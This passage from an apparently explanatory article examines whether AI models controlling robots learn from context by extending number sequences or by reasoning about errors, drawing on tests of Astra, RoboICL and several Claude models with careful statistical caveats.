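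Success also depended on the number of movements per reply. It fell to 11.4% when Astra had to plan four movements each time, and rose to 20.0% when it could choose between one and four. Continuing a sequence for several steps evidently works in some situations, but in others Astra needs feedback after each movement.

### Reversed axes and mirrored images

Zhang and colleagues changed the meaning of the numbers more directly by reversing the sign of every position coordinate, so that a command to move to 0.4 m had to be written as −0.4. This preserves the patterns in the sequence, much as the random-token tests did with the grid puzzles. In other trials, they altered the images or disturbed the robot's movements. The task was to pick up a named object in eight layouts that Astra had solved under normal conditions.

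| Change | Successes |
|---|---|
| None | 8 of 8 |
| Images upside down | 8 of 8 |
| Images mirrored left to right | 6 of 8 |
| No overhead camera | 6 of 8 |
| Coordinates reversed | 4 of 8 |
| Only one wrist camera | 3 of 8 |
| Random error of about 10 cm in each movement | 3 of 8 |

Eight trials can show that Astra sometimes copes with a change, but they are too few to measure how often. Four successes out of eight are compatible with a true success rate from about 16% to 84%, and six out of eight with a rate from about 35% to 97%. Because these ranges overlap so much, we can't conclude from the results that reversed coordinates are harder for Astra than mirrored images.

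Astra's perfect score on the unchanged task is also misleading, because Zhang and colleagues chose layouts that it had already solved. It succeeded in 84% of all 50 normal trials of this task. At that rate, it would succeed in six or fewer of eight new trials 37% of the time, so mirroring the images may have had no effect. It would succeed in four or fewer about 3% of the time, so reversing the coordinates probably did make the task harder, though by an unknown amount.

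The description of the movement command also gave Astra a clue that the coordinates were reversed. It listed the permitted range for each coordinate, and the range for height was now −1.565 to −0.7 m instead of 0.7 to 1.565 m. A model could have guessed the change before moving, since tables aren't normally below the floor.

In one successful trial with reversed coordinates, Astra moved the gripper and then identified the near edge of the table in the wrist camera's image. It wrote that its "forward/back estimate was reversed" and tried to move the other way. The software rejected that command as unreachable, but after further corrections Astra picked up the scissors on its 19th call. The image revealed the mistake, so extending a column of numbers can't fully explain the correction.

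### Better on later attempts

The third prediction is that models should improve as they gather experience. Berman and colleagues found that newer Claude models started simple control tasks about as badly as older ones but improved much more over later attempts. One task, TwinFlipper, was a pinball-like game that the researchers invented so that no model could have learned it in training. The model uses flippers to keep a ball in the air as long as possible. Hitting the ball hard works to some extent, but controlled bounces work much better.

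On TwinFlipper, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did slightly better than later models on their first attempts, but Opus 4.5 and 4.6 improved more when they tried again. Mythos Preview was a partial exception to the general trend, because many of its first attempts at balancing a pendulum were already better.

The comparison of the average first attempt with the average best attempt exaggerates learning. The average roll of a die is 3.5, but the highest of five rolls averages 5.4, with no learning involved. A model whose attempts vary more will also appear to learn more. The difference between generations is still interesting because their first attempts were so similar, but some of it could come from differences in how much their attempts vary.

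The gains on TwinFlipper also came when the models wrote Python programs to control the flippers, and revising a program after seeing it fail is different from extending a sequence of forces. Every model did badly when it chose the forces directly. But direct control of a bouncing ball is a harsh test of pattern extension, because a tiny difference in one bounce soon leads to a completely different path.

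Another experiment looks more like the 2023 tests. Each model received a map of an L-shaped hallway and had to write every command for a four-legged robot in advance, with no camera. All the models improved after practice runs on the same course, and Mythos Preview did well after one. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 succeeded even after 20 practice runs. Berman and colleagues conclude that the models were learning a particular sequence, not how to plan a route in general. Adjusting an earlier sequence towards a better result is roughly what text-davinci-003 did in its grid world.

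### How much history do they use?

Berman and colleagues also removed most of the history from the prompt while models controlled a robot arm, leaving the first 10 turns and the last 6 or 12. Only Opus 4.6 became significantly worse, and some models improved. The other models seem to have relied mainly on their instructions and the last few results. However, even the best model rarely completed a task under direct control, so a drop in performance there would have been hard to detect.

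Liu and colleagues found older events more useful. With 12 records from the current attempt, RoboICL averaged 80.3 on four tasks when the records were spread over the whole attempt, and 73.5 when it used the first record and the latest 11. The gain from spreading them out was largest for building a tower, at 14 points.

Older records can help even when they don't reveal a pattern. Some RoboDojo tasks require the robot to remember how the scene looked at the start, and RoboICL did especially well on two of them. It scored 100 at covering blocks and 80 at swapping two T-shaped pieces, while Astra scored 49 and 18 in Zhang and colleagues' setup. A saved image of the starting scene may be enough to explain much of the difference.

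### Extrapolation or reasoning about the error?

Suppose a model sends the command x = 40 and the gripper stops at 44, then sends 50 and the gripper stops at 54. To reach 60, the model should send 56. It could find this answer by extending the pattern in the two pairs of numbers, without using the fact that they describe a robot. It could also reason in words that the arm overshoots by 4 cm and subtract that amount. Both methods produce the same command, so a successful correction doesn't show which one the model used.

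The two methods differ when the useful information isn't in the numbers. In one RoboICL trial, Astra had to drop a coin into a narrow slot. It wrote that the slot was slightly to the right of the coin in the wrist camera's image, then commanded sideways steps of a few millimetres and a slight turn. It completed the task after several more corrections. The size and direction of those steps had to come largely from the camera images. With one demonstration, RoboICL averaged 78 on this task over 50 layouts, while Astra had scored 16 in the original test.

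Astra's notes are still imperfect evidence of how it chooses its movements, because it may write a sensible explanation for a command it would have chosen anyway. Zhang and colleagues also never removed the history or the notes to see whether the corrections stopped.

A larger reasoning budget mostly didn't help in Berman and colleagues' tests, and on simple control tasks newer models got worse with more reasoning. This suggests that deliberate reasoning about errors isn't the main cause of improvement. The clearest exception to this pattern was Mythos Preview steering a robot that could already walk. The model's navigation score rose from 40 at a low reasoning setting to 54 at the highest. Whether more reasoning helps may depend on the task, since planning a route takes more reasoning than balancing a pendulum.

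Astra's best results are hard to explain by numerical extrapolation alone, because they often depend on images, written strategies or code. But the results with the larger towel and the long hallway suggest that current models still sometimes repeat or adjust a specific motion when the task requires a more general solution.

### Policies that learn from examples after robot training

Other developers train policies on recorded robot or human movements specifically so that the policies can use examples. Zhang and colleagues describe several such policies. ICRT (2024) takes recorded robot trajectories as its prompt, while Skild S1 and GEN-1.5 (both 2026) can work from a single demonstration. RoboTTT (2026) encodes long demonstrations or histories in "fast weights", which change while the policy is in use, so it stretches the usual definition of in-context learning.

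ICRT learns by next-token prediction, as a language model does, but from robot trajectories. If such a policy can learn a new task from its prompt, the ability need not come from predicting words. Earlier results with handwritten characters and numerical tables also suggested this.

Robot training also likely has an advantage over text, because a policy that trains on several recordings of the same task in a row directly practices using a recording from one layout to act in another. Astra seems to have struggled with this. Text gives a model plenty of practice at using earlier parts of a document, but very little at deciding which parts of a movement should change when a cup is in a different place.

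Text may still have contributed to a policy trained on robot data, because the policy can start from a vision-language model and learn to use demonstrations later. Generalist's series may be the clearest exception, because the company trained GEN-1, the predecessor of GEN-1.5, from scratch. If GEN-1.5 was also built without a language model, it shows that text isn't necessary for learning a robot task from one example.

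Text could still be useful to a laboratory with less data. GEN-1's half a million hours of data came mainly from people who wore or held capture devices while doing manual tasks, and few laboratories could collect that much. Liu and colleagues got useful behaviour from Astra with one to three demonstrations per task and no further training, but only because OpenAI had already trained Astra, and that training may have included robot data.
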